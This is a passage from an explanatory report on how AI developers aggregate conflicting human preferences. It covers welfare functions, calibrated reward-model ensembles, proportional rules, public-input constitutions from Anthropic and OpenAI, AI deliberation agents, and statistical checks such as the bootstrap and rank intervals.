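When $\alpha=1$, this is the average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes the weighted product $\prod_g v_g^{w_g}$, or *Nash welfare*, and as $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$, it becomes the utility of the worst-off group. If the model can give only blunt or gentle answers, the best share of blunt ones, $p$, satisfies $p/(1-p)=(0.6/0.4)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$.

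| $\alpha$ | Best share of blunt answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0 (product) | 60% |
| −1 | 55% |
| −∞ (worst-off) | 50% |

So in this example the product of utilities gives exactly proportional mixing. The result also depends on the weights. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) weights every group equally regardless of size, which would give 50 per cent under the product.

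*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out another advantage of the product, which is that multiplying one party's utilities by a constant doesn't change the best policy. If the 40 reported utilities twice as large, maximizing the average would switch to gentle answers every time, but maximizing the product would still give a 60 to 40 split. This protects against exaggeration, but it also gives no extra weight to people who really do care twice as much.

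The product is sensitive to the zero point instead. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities raises the best share of blunt answers from 60 to 80 per cent, and adding 2 raises it to 100. Comparisons don't determine this constant, so Zhong and colleagues fix it by assumption and acknowledge that a different choice could change the policy. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes, in a different setting, that one person with zero welfare makes both the product and the minimum zero, however well everyone else does. Using groups instead of individuals makes this less likely, but it also hides badly served people in groups that do well on average.

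To fit the model, Zhong and colleagues assume that the dataset records which group each comparison came from. They estimate all the groups' rewards together, using shared features, and calculate a margin of error for each. They then choose the policy with the highest product under the least favourable rewards within those margins, so that the choice doesn't rely on an estimate the data barely support. Their error bound improves on separate fitting only if the number of groups is well above the square of the number of shared features. With eight features, that means well over 64 groups. The guarantee would therefore help a developer who treats each annotator as a group more than one who has two groups.

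Their main example has two equal groups, one ranking A, B, C and the other C, B, A, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for first, second and third choices. Every pairwise contest in the pooled data is a tie, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. With the group labels, both the product and the minimum of the groups' utilities favour B over A or C. But giving A on half the prompts and C on the other half also gives each group an average of 0.5. Because these functions score a whole policy, they can't distinguish compromising on every question from taking turns, even if one group's turns all fall on the questions that matter least.

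### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses no group labels. The method trains a small set of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for each pair of responses, the total weight $\hat p$ of the models that score the first response higher equals the share $p$ of annotators who prefer it. The aim is to make the average of $(\hat p-p)^2$ small. In the feedback example, two models are enough, one with weight 0.6 that scores blunt answers higher and one with weight 0.4 that scores gentle answers higher.

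Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares, but a good approximation needs few models, for the same reason that a small poll can be informative. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and use their preferences as the models, the expected squared error is at most $1/(4k)$. Some set of 25 models therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points or less.

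In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. The first model learns from the vote shares, and each later model learns from the errors that remain. They recalculate the weights after each addition. They tested sets of up to eight models, based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. Two to four models were usually enough to beat the best possible single model that predicts a unanimous vote on every pair, and the gains levelled off at about six.

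That baseline is weak, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60 to 40 split, though it can't supply several policies that each suit different people. The models in each set did rank new responses differently, but the tests didn't include users or fully trained policies. The method also needs several votes on each pair, which many datasets lack. Even with four votes per pair, a perfect set would show an average squared error of 0.06 on a 60 to 40 pair from sampling alone.

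Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee that people's favourites survive. Both of these sets of models reproduce the three majorities in the assisted-dying example exactly.

| Ranking by each model | Weights in the first set | Weights in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 52% | 12% |
| A, C, B | | 40% |
| B, C, A | 8% | 48% |
| C, B, A | 40% | |

If the system picks a model at random and gives that model's top-ranked response, it declines to answer 40 per cent of the time with the first set of models and never with the second, although 40 of the 100 annotators rank declining first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that only richer questions, such as asking annotators to rank several responses or pick the best of them, can fix this.

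### Shares in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim directly at people's first choices. Ideally, a response that a share $w_i$ of people rank first would get probability $w_i$, as when a randomly drawn annotator decides. Pairwise data don't reveal $w_i$, but they do limit it. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to its toughest rival, so $w_i$ can't exceed

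$$u_i=\min_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j).$$

The rule gives each response a probability in proportion to this limit, $\pi_i=u_i/\sum_j u_j$. In the assisted-dying example, the calculation is as follows.

| Response | Limit $u_i$ | Probability | Actual first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 37% | 31% |
| B | 0.48 | 34% | 29% |
| C | 0.40 | 29% | 40% |

Kim and colleagues prove that the rule has four properties:

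- **Monotonicity.** Moving a response up in people's rankings can't reduce its probability.
- **Unanimity.** The policy favours a response over another that everyone likes less.
- **Population-proportional alignment.** Every response gets at least a fraction $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its share of first choices. Here that is $1/1.40$, or 71 per cent, and C gets exactly that.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group that makes up a share $w$ of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting its preferences.

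RLHF and Nash learning lack the last two properties, because a bare majority can determine the entire result. No rule that is proportional in this sense can always choose the Condorcet winner.

The limit on manipulation is loose for small groups, since it would allow 5 per cent of people to control just over half the policy. Kim and colleagues also give a tighter limit, $u/(u+1-w)$, which is 40 per cent for the annotators who rank C first. If these 40 annotators lie, they do best by all reporting C, A, B, which weakens B and raises C from 29 to 33 per cent.

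The guarantee of proportionality weakens as the number of responses $m$ grows, because no method based on pairwise data can guarantee more than a fraction $2/m$ of the fair share in every population. Near-copies of a response can also increase its total probability. If the model writes a second refusal identical to C, both copies have a limit of 0.40, and the total probability of refusing rises from 29 to 44 per cent. To prevent this, a developer would have to merge similar responses first.

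A variant of the rule multiplies each $u_i$ by $e^{\rho u_i}$. Increasing $\rho$ moves the policy from proportional shares towards the majority's choice. In the example, the probabilities are 54, 33 and 13 per cent with $\rho=10$, and A gets 98 per cent with $\rho=100$.

The experiments show a trade-off between proportionality and win rate. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice beat a random film 78 per cent of the time, but some films that people ranked first had no chance of selection. The proportional rule won only 60 per cent of the time but gave every film at least 49 per cent of its fair share. A group that misreported its preferences gained 6 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1 point under Nash learning and less than 0.1 points under the new rule with $\rho=1$.

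The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions about favourite colours, and the worst-served colour got 9 per cent of its fair share, compared with none under DPO. When they used more realistic prompts and GPT-4.1 simulated the annotators, the figure rose from 38 to 50 per cent for groups that differed in preferred style, but only from 13 to 14 per cent for groups that differed in expertise.

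### What users receive

None of these methods determines what a user sees. The system could show one compromise answer, an answer drawn at random, several answers together, or an answer matched to the user.

**A compromise** suits cases where everyone has to share one text. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a model that writes consensus statements for a group. A reward model uses each person's written opinion to predict how much they will agree with a statement, and a welfare function combines the predictions. But a compromise may not exist, and a statement that nobody objects to may have little substance.

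**A random mixture** makes behaviour unpredictable. If the model is blunt 60 per cent of the time, a user who asks the same question twice gets two different kinds of answer 48 per cent of the time. The developer could instead pick a permanent style at random for each user, but 48 per cent of users would then get the style they don't want, and it would be better to ask users which they prefer. As with maximal lotteries, randomness suits creative requests better than the assisted-dying one. Refusing 29 per cent of users at random doesn't help the people who think the model should always refuse. Halpern and colleagues say that calibration may be inappropriate for highly contested questions, where a neutral answer is often safer.

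**Showing several answers together** avoids the lottery but gives users more to read. It can also make a fringe view look as common as a mainstream one unless the system shows how many people hold each.

**Matching** gives everyone in the feedback example a total of 10, which no shared policy can do. The difficulty is learning what each user wants. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between the bias from pooling people who differ and the variance from fitting each model to less data. Suppose the population is evenly split between two styles and one user prefers the first 80 per cent of the time. A pooled estimate is wrong by 30 percentage points for that user. An estimate from the user's own answers has a standard error of 28 points after two answers and 13 after ten, so even a short history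 is worth using.

The main objection to matching is that it can reinforce what people already believe. Halpern and colleagues argue that a small set of models limits this risk, but they don't test the claim, and two models divided along political lines could still create two echo chambers. A better safeguard is for developers to let users choose how blunt or detailed an answer is while keeping the facts the same for everyone. Matching also can't settle cases where the answer affects other people, such as what the model may write about a user's neighbour.

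### Which groups and preferences should count

Whoever defines the groups can decide who the minority is. If the 40 people who want gentle feedback are made up of 30 who want encouragement and 10 who want less criticism, a method with two groups may serve only the 30. Halpern and colleagues add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Their method and the proportional rule avoid the problem by working from vote shares, but vote shares don't show whether any particular group is well served. Zhong and colleagues prefer to let people, rather than the algorithm, choose the groups and their weights, which at least lets others challenge the choice.

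Some minority preferences should get no weight. If 1 per cent of annotators want insults, a proportional policy would insult people in about 10,000 of every million answers. Maximising the lowest group's score is worse because it ignores group size. If nobody else can tolerate insults, the policy could still produce them in half its answers.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove models that disagree unusually often with the population, with little loss of calibration. But this removes views for being rare, whether or not they are harmful. If the population splits 95 to 5 in the same way on every prompt, the minority's model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 95 per cent of the time and the majority's 5 per cent, so the minority's model counts as an outlier. The 5 per cent might want insults, or they might want answers that respect their religion. A developer can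 separate these cases by ruling out harmful responses before aggregation, but someone has to write the rules for what counts as harmful, and a majority could use them to exclude a minority it merely dislikes.

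## Turning public votes into written rules for a model

A developer who wants to rule out harmful responses before aggregating votes needs a written definition of harm, and the public can help write it. In one of the two best-documented attempts to involve the public, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans in 2023 to propose rules and vote on them, then trained a model on the resulting rules. In the other, OpenAI asked people in 19 countries in 2025 to rank a model's responses, and used the rankings to revise rules it had already written.

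### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The organisers of *Collective Constitutional AI* recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had submitted off-topic statements in pilots. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, which is about 38 per person and 34 per statement. (The project's published accounts give 34 as the number per person.)

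| Step | What remained | Who decided, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1,127 statements | Participants, by submitting them |
| Moderation | 275 statements | The Collective Intelligence Project, by criteria set in advance |
| Selection | 95 distinct ideas | Participants' votes, through a consensus score |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | Researchers, by agreement among themselves |

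The consensus score comes from Polis, the voting platform. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divides them into clusters, here two. The score of a statement $s$ is the product of the estimated agreement rates in the clusters $g$:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. Suppose the larger cluster contains 65 per cent of participants, roughly as it did here.

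| Statement | Larger cluster agrees | Smaller cluster agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 |
| Second | 78% | 94% | 84% | 0.73 |

The first statement has slightly more support overall, but the second has the higher score because neither cluster dislikes it much. The score is a form of Nash welfare that gives both clusters equal weight regardless of size. This protects a minority only if the minority forms its own cluster. If a tenth of the people in each cluster rejected a statement that everybody else accepted, the statement would still score 0.81.

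The organisers set the cut-off at 0.723, the score at which the public's list had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution. With two clusters, a statement needs about 85 per cent agreement in each to pass. If Polis had found four clusters, the same cut-off would have required 92 per cent in each. The cut-off was close to the median score of 0.70. Even if all the votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have had only about 139 votes, giving a score near the cut-off a standard error of about 0.05. Another sample of Americans could easily have produced a somewhat different constitution.

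The score also excluded both sides of some disagreements. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* post, the statements that failed for lack of consensus included one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The model therefore received no instruction from the public on which should come first.

### Training on the public's principles

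The researchers rewrote each statement as an instruction for choosing between two responses. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's 75 principles and the other with the 58 that Anthropic had written for Claude.

In this training, a language model compares responses according to the principles, which amounts to a second vote with the principles as voters. If every principle is equally likely to be used, the reward model's scores follow the Borda rule under ideal conditions, just as they do with human annotators. A principle that nearly everyone supported counts no more than one that barely passed, but a topic with several principles counts more than a topic with one. The researchers merged duplicates for this reason, yet at least six of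 the 75 principles still concern truthfulness or misinformation.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores convert win rates in head-to-head comparisons into points. A gap of 22 points means raters would judge the Anthropic-constitution model more harmless about 53 per cent of the time. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes this difference as barely statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

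The two models differed most clearly in social bias. The public-constitution model was less biased in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of stereotypes. The reduction was especially large for disability, which fits the public's principle about accessibility for people with disabilities. The models also handled controversy differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public-constitution model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

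These results show that public rules can replace a company's own without making a model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the votes caused the differences between the models. The researchers trained only one model per constitution, so nobody knows how much two models with the same constitution would have differed. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. They had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a given principle.

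When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude's constitution, but it did not replace that constitution with the public one.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI had already run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. For its August 2025 study, it recruited about 1,000 people, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four responses to each prompt. One response came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different realistic opinions about the best answer. Participants also explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added their own. They did not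 read the Model Spec.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI instructed a reasoning model to rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

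The figure of 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agreed with each other. Suppose agreement means ordering a pair of responses the same way. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair, a ranker that always sided with the majority would score 80 per cent, and no ranker could do better. But if people were unanimous on every pair, a score of 80 per cent would mean that the Spec contradicted everyone on a fifth of the pairs. The score also depends on the choice of prompts. If agreement were 90 per cent on honesty and 60 per cent on politics, an equal mix would average 75 per cent, and a mix with four times as many honesty prompts as politics prompts would average 84 per cent.

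The ranker is also a source of error. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that another model might rank the responses differently. The ranker had also learned from human preference data, so some of its agreement with participants may come from that training rather than the Spec.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes:

- **Automated.** A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested new wording. The ranker then applied the new wording, and OpenAI kept suggestions that increased agreement with the participants' rankings.
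- **Led by a researcher.** A researcher read the responses as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each one.

The automated method's implicit voting rule is to increase average agreement. If agreement is counted by pairs, this is close to the Kemeny rule, except that it can choose only rankings that some version of the Spec would produce. Unlike the Polis score, it allows a large group to outvote a small one. Suppose a change raises agreement from 70 to 90 per cent among 65 per cent of people and lowers it from 70 to 50 per cent among the rest. Average agreement rises from 70 to 76 per cent, but the product of the two groups' rates falls from 0.49 to 0.45. The researcher's method has no fixed voting rule, which makes it harder to check. However, in one conversation it showed that participants would want the model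 to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

### Which changes OpenAI made

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users and developers can't override.

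According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes to OpenAI's Model Spec included new guidance on political content. The two main proposals OpenAI did not adopt would have allowed erotica for adults and more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI's general explanation was that participants had judged individual responses without having to consider wider effects, such as mass political persuasion or risks to children's safety.

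Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December 2025 (eWeek, *OpenAI Eases Rules*, 2025). He described this as treating adults like adults, and did not present it as a result of the survey. The announcement drew enough criticism that he felt the need to defend it, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Participants who prefer one response to another may not speak for the wider public on whether a company should offer that kind of response to everyone.

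The arrangements had changed little by March 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. People outside the company can influence the Spec through surveys, feedback forms and published criticism, but they have no vote on it.

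Other organisations have continued to gather public views. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions citizens' assemblies on AI in Snohomish County and Utah, and a programme that began at Meta with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and now includes other companies. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies, these projects let people discuss questions before answering them. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, also says that many early public-input projects had little connection to the decisions that companies and governments made.

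### Systems that write the options

In both studies, people could vote only on statements or responses that somebody had already written. A language model can instead write new options after reading what people think.

The **Habermas Machine** (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) writes a statement that a group might endorse. Participants write their opinions, and a language model drafts several candidate statements from them. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to select a winner. Participants can then criticise the winner, and the system revises it in response. Participants often preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026).

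The Schulze method suits this task because near-copies of a statement have little effect on the result. Wrong predictions are a bigger concern because the groups can be small. If five people choose between two statements and the model predicts each person's preference correctly 80 per cent of the time, it will get one of the five wrong on average.

| True vote | Chance that the predicted vote has the same winner |
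|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 94% |
| 4 to 1 | 85% |
| 3 to 2 | 65% |

The round of criticism is an important safeguard because it lets people respond to a statement that the model wrongly predicted they would like. But they can't bring back a better candidate statement that they never saw.

**Generative social choice**, which Fish and colleagues proposed in 2024, produces several statements that represent a population's views in proportion to how many people hold them. If $k$ statements are to represent $n$ people, each statement should represent $n/k$ of them.

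1. From everyone who doesn't yet have a statement, find the $n/k$ people who could be most satisfied by a single new statement, judging by the least satisfied of them, and write that statement.
2. Assign those people to the statement and set them aside.
3. Repeat until there are $k$ statements.

The method guarantees that no group of $n/k$ people is overlooked. This means that if everyone in such a group would rate some possible statement at level $\theta$ or higher, at least one of them rates their assigned statement at $\theta$ or higher.

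To see why, suppose such a group exists, and consider the first round in which one of its members received a statement. The whole group was still available when that round began, so the method could have written the statement that all of them rate at least $\theta$. It selected the statement with the highest minimum rating among the people assigned to it, so everyone assigned in that round rated their statement at least $\theta$. This includes the member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

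In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people want blunt feedback and 40 want gentle feedback. If each side likes only statements that support its own view, a list of five has three statements favouring bluntness and two favouring gentleness. If the five most popular statements were chosen instead, all five would favour bluntness. The Polis score would rule out both kinds.

The guarantee assumes that the language model can find the best statement for any group and predict everyone's ratings correctly. Errors in either weaken it. Five statements that represent different people can also contradict each other, so the list can't serve directly as a constitution for one model. It would be more useful for identifying which views the writers of a constitution need to address, or for designing several default styles that users can choose between.

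### Agents that deliberate for people

Both systems need people to take part in every decision. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested a way to reduce that demand. A language model briefly interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents.

The first trial used 1,000 simulated discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents. The simulated participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. Participants found the rule they most wanted in their own group's final policy 90 per cent of the time, but they also found it in the policy of a group that had not included them 69 per cent of the time. People with different views can easily agree on a list of general rules, especially if the list is long enough to include everyone's favourite.

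The researchers therefore switched to a task that required trade-offs, in which agents divided a budget among four priorities. On the topic of privacy, for example, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data. A separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget and revised it after each round of discussion.

The study measured a person's influence by how much their preferred budget overlapped with the final one. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the overlap is 90 per cent. In 6,000 simulated discussions using five of Google's Gemini models, the average overlap was 75.0 per cent for people represented by an agent and 68.8 per cent for people who had taken no part. Having an agent therefore increased the overlap by about 6.2 percentage points.

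| Difference in the agent's instructions or position | Gain in overlap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| States the person's preferred numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaks last in each round instead of first | 1.8 |

The influence an agent gains by writing long messages is thus more than half of what a person gains by having an agent at all. In a similar experiment with models from five companies, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large had the least. If people had to supply their own agents, those with access to better models could get more of what they wanted.

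This process has no voting rule, so the Policy Writer decides how much weight to give each agent, and it can mistake length or stubbornness for strong support. Averaging the five preferred budgets would give everyone equal weight, but people could then gain by exaggerating. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but have not tested this.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three processes in random order. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them in one, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. The study's headline result, which comes from one of three measures of satisfaction, is that being represented by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly.

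| Measure | Agent's advantage over single AI | Direct discussion's advantage over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of the three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The advantages are measured in standard deviations. By any of these measures, people liked having an agent better than the single AI, and they thought it almost as fair as speaking for themselves. But the direct discussion had only one human in it, so the experiment doesn't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly between preferring that and preferring an agent. Eighty per cent were also at least moderately worried about manipulation.

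Such agents may be most useful in decisions where people would otherwise have no say, such as those involving confidential information, but the experiment did not test that case. People changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points after taking part directly and by 13.9 after an agent took part for them, so those who delegate may miss some of the arguments that would have changed their minds.

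### Who controls the questions and the result

Organisers of public-input projects choose what people vote on, and critics can object to this. In the Anthropic project, moderators removed about three quarters of the submitted statements. Many were duplicates or nonsense, but some removals depended on judgement. For example, the moderators excluded the statement that an AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so. Models that can send emails could make such reports, so the public's view on this would now be useful.

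The organisers also supplied 21 statements to start the process, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They argue that these had little effect because participants soon added many more. That may be true of the votes, but the starting statements also affect the comparison between the two constitutions, which overlapped by about half. One similarity Anthropic cites, a public principle on freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, repeats one of the seven almost word for word, so it shows that the public approved of Anthropic's idea, not that people thought of it independently.

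The developers' best reply is that they published their decisions and data. Anyone can take the Anthropic votes, change the cut-off or restore an excluded statement, and see how the constitution would differ. OpenAI also released its data. But publication doesn't help with questions that nobody asked, and OpenAI chose all the prompts in its study.

A second objection is that developers can reject whatever the public decides. OpenAI replies that participants lacked information its staff had, including about misuse and what its models can reliably do. This is a good reason to review proposals, and a company that is legally responsible for its product will probably insist on some control. But it doesn't explain why the company should be the only judge of its own reasons. Rose suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that would give the public oversight as well as input. More modestly,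 a developer could say in advance which rules are open to change, what level of support would change them, and who would hear an appeal if it refused.

Anthropic also argues that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design, and the principle on disability supports this. Consulting people is enough to get this benefit, but a company that only consults them shouldn't describe its model as democratically governed.

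### When people like the rule but not the behaviour

People may support every rule in a constitution and still dislike what the rules imply together. Suppose the public votes on two rules that are relevant when a user asks for a campaign message aimed at one group of voters.

| Share of people | Treat political requests like any others | Writing for a chosen audience is ordinary help | The model should write the message |
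|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Agree | Agree | Yes |
| One third | Agree | Disagree | No |
| One third | Disagree | Agree | No |
| Result | Passes, 2 to 1 | Passes, 2 to 1 | Fails, 2 to 1 |

A model that follows both rules writes the message, although two thirds of people think it shouldn't. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A high cut-off helps, because if 85 per cent of people support each of two rules, at least 70 per cent must support both. But this protection weakens as rules are added. If each of 75 principles had 90 per cent support, the average person would not support seven or eight of them.

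Rules can also conflict. One of the public's principles is to choose the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", and another is to avoid responses that help with unlawful acts. The Anthropic project left such trade-offs to the model. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the problem to that of judges, who work out what a general rule means by applying it to particular cases. OpenAI makes a similar comparison and includes worked examples in its Spec for this reason.

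Anthropic's participants voted on rules without seeing how a model would apply them. OpenAI's participants ranked responses but never saw the rules that the company derived from them, and OpenAI lists this as a limitation of the study. Even a rule that people have approved may not change the model as intended. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the Spec, fail to cover unusual situations, or teach the model to give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

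It replies that a written rule at least lets people tell whether a behaviour is deliberate or a mistake, and it has published tests of whether its models follow the Spec. Those tests don't measure whether the public likes the result. To find that out, a developer could show participants the proposed rule, responses that people have written to follow it exactly, and the trained model's own responses. If participants support the rule but dislike the written responses, the rule needs rewording. If they like the written responses but not the model's, the fault is in the training.

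## Checking whether the result can be trusted

A developer can run most checks on the votes before training anything. If another hundred people might have chosen a different response, it is much cheaper to find that out before training than after.

### Sampling error

In the running example, the 52 per cent share for response A over response B has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 42 to 62 per cent. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points takes about 2,400 people:

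$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} = 2{,}401.$$

Even with that many, if the true share is 52 per cent, about half of all samples will give an interval that includes 50 per cent. Reducing that to one sample in five takes about 4,900 people. These figures are for a single question. For rules that score alternatives, Qiu proves that a number of answers roughly proportional to the number of issues to be decided is enough.

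No simple formula gives the error of a procedure that weights the answers, fits a model and then applies a voting rule. The *bootstrap* estimates it by repeating the whole procedure on imitation samples:

1. Draw 100 annotators at random from the original 100, with replacement, and keep all of each person's answers together. Some people will appear several times, and about 37 won't appear at all.
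2. Repeat every later step on the new sample, including the weighting, the fitting and any choice of rule that depended on the data.
3. Record the winner, repeat at least 1,000 times, and report how often each alternative wins.

The table gives approximate results for the running example, with ties broken at random.

| Winner by | A | B | C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 12% | 7% | 81% | |
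| Borda | 34% | 60% | 6% | |
| Winning every pairwise contest | 45% | 34% | 2% | 19% |

A trustworthy winner would come first in nearly every resample, and none of these winners does. The 60 per cent for B under Borda measures how stable B's win is across resamples, not the chance that B would win in the whole population, because every resample comes from the same hundred people and repeats whatever was unusual about them.

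Resampling individual comparisons instead of people makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose 40 annotators judge 250 prompts each. On average they choose the more cautious response half the time, but their rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If all 10,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.5 points. Resampling by person gives about 1.7 points, and another 10,000 answers from the same 40 people would barely reduce it.

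Prompts are a sample too, and developers can resample them in the same way. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) resamples whole test documents and refits a Bradley–Terry model each time. Retraining a large language model 1,000 times is impractical, but a developer could refit the reward model on 20 resamples and see how often its ranking of important responses changes.

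### Intervals for scores and ranks

For a fitted Bradley–Terry model there is a quicker approximation, which *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes. The second derivatives of the log-likelihood show how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values. Inverting the matrix of these derivatives, with its sign reversed and one score held fixed, gives the scores' covariance matrix $V$. Since only differences between scores mean anything, the useful quantity is

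$$\operatorname{Var}(s_i - s_j) = V_{ii} + V_{jj} - 2V_{ij}.$$

The earlier fitting example had 70 comparisons of three responses. If they are independent, the results are as follows.

| Pair | Score difference | Standard error | 95% interval for the share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.08 | 0.34 | 60% to 85% |
| A and C | 1.46 | 0.47 | 63% to 92% |
| B and C | 0.38 | 0.41 | 40% to 76% |

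A is clearly first, but either B or C could be second. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general method. For each alternative, the method counts how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, after correcting for the number of tests. If 3 of 45 models are significantly better than a given model and 30 are significantly worse, its rank is between 4th and 15th.

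Applied to 45 models on LMArena, the method put Gemini 2.5 Pro alone in first place, but the rank intervals for the next seven models all lay between 2nd and 8th. The model listed 17th could have been anywhere from 10th to 21st, and a leaderboard that prints only the order doesn't show this uncertainty.

Rank intervals read directly from the bootstrap, without the tests, can be unreliable when models are tied. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with some tied models, these intervals contained the true rank only about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the counting method. This happens because tied models still come out in some order in the original data, and the resamples tend to repeat that chance order.

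More votes narrow these intervals, but a model's rank can still vary from task to task. To predict how a model will rank on a new kind of task, Neuhof and Benjamini compute a separate *prediction interval*. With 20 tasks, for example, it could run from the third-lowest lower limit among the 20 rank intervals to the third-highest upper limit. If each task's interval contains the model's true rank 95 per cent of the time, the prediction interval contains its rank on a new task at least 65 per cent of the time. The new task has to come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is a strong assumption for a model that people will use in unexpected ways.

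### Changing the procedure

A result that holds under resampling can still depend on a choice the developer could reasonably have made differently, so the next check is to change those choices one at a time.

| Change in the running example | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use plurality, Borda or Copeland | C, B or A wins |
| Reduce refusals to less than a fifth of the compared responses | The reward model's favourite changes from B to A |
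| Give the two age groups equal weight | The majority for A over B becomes a majority for B |
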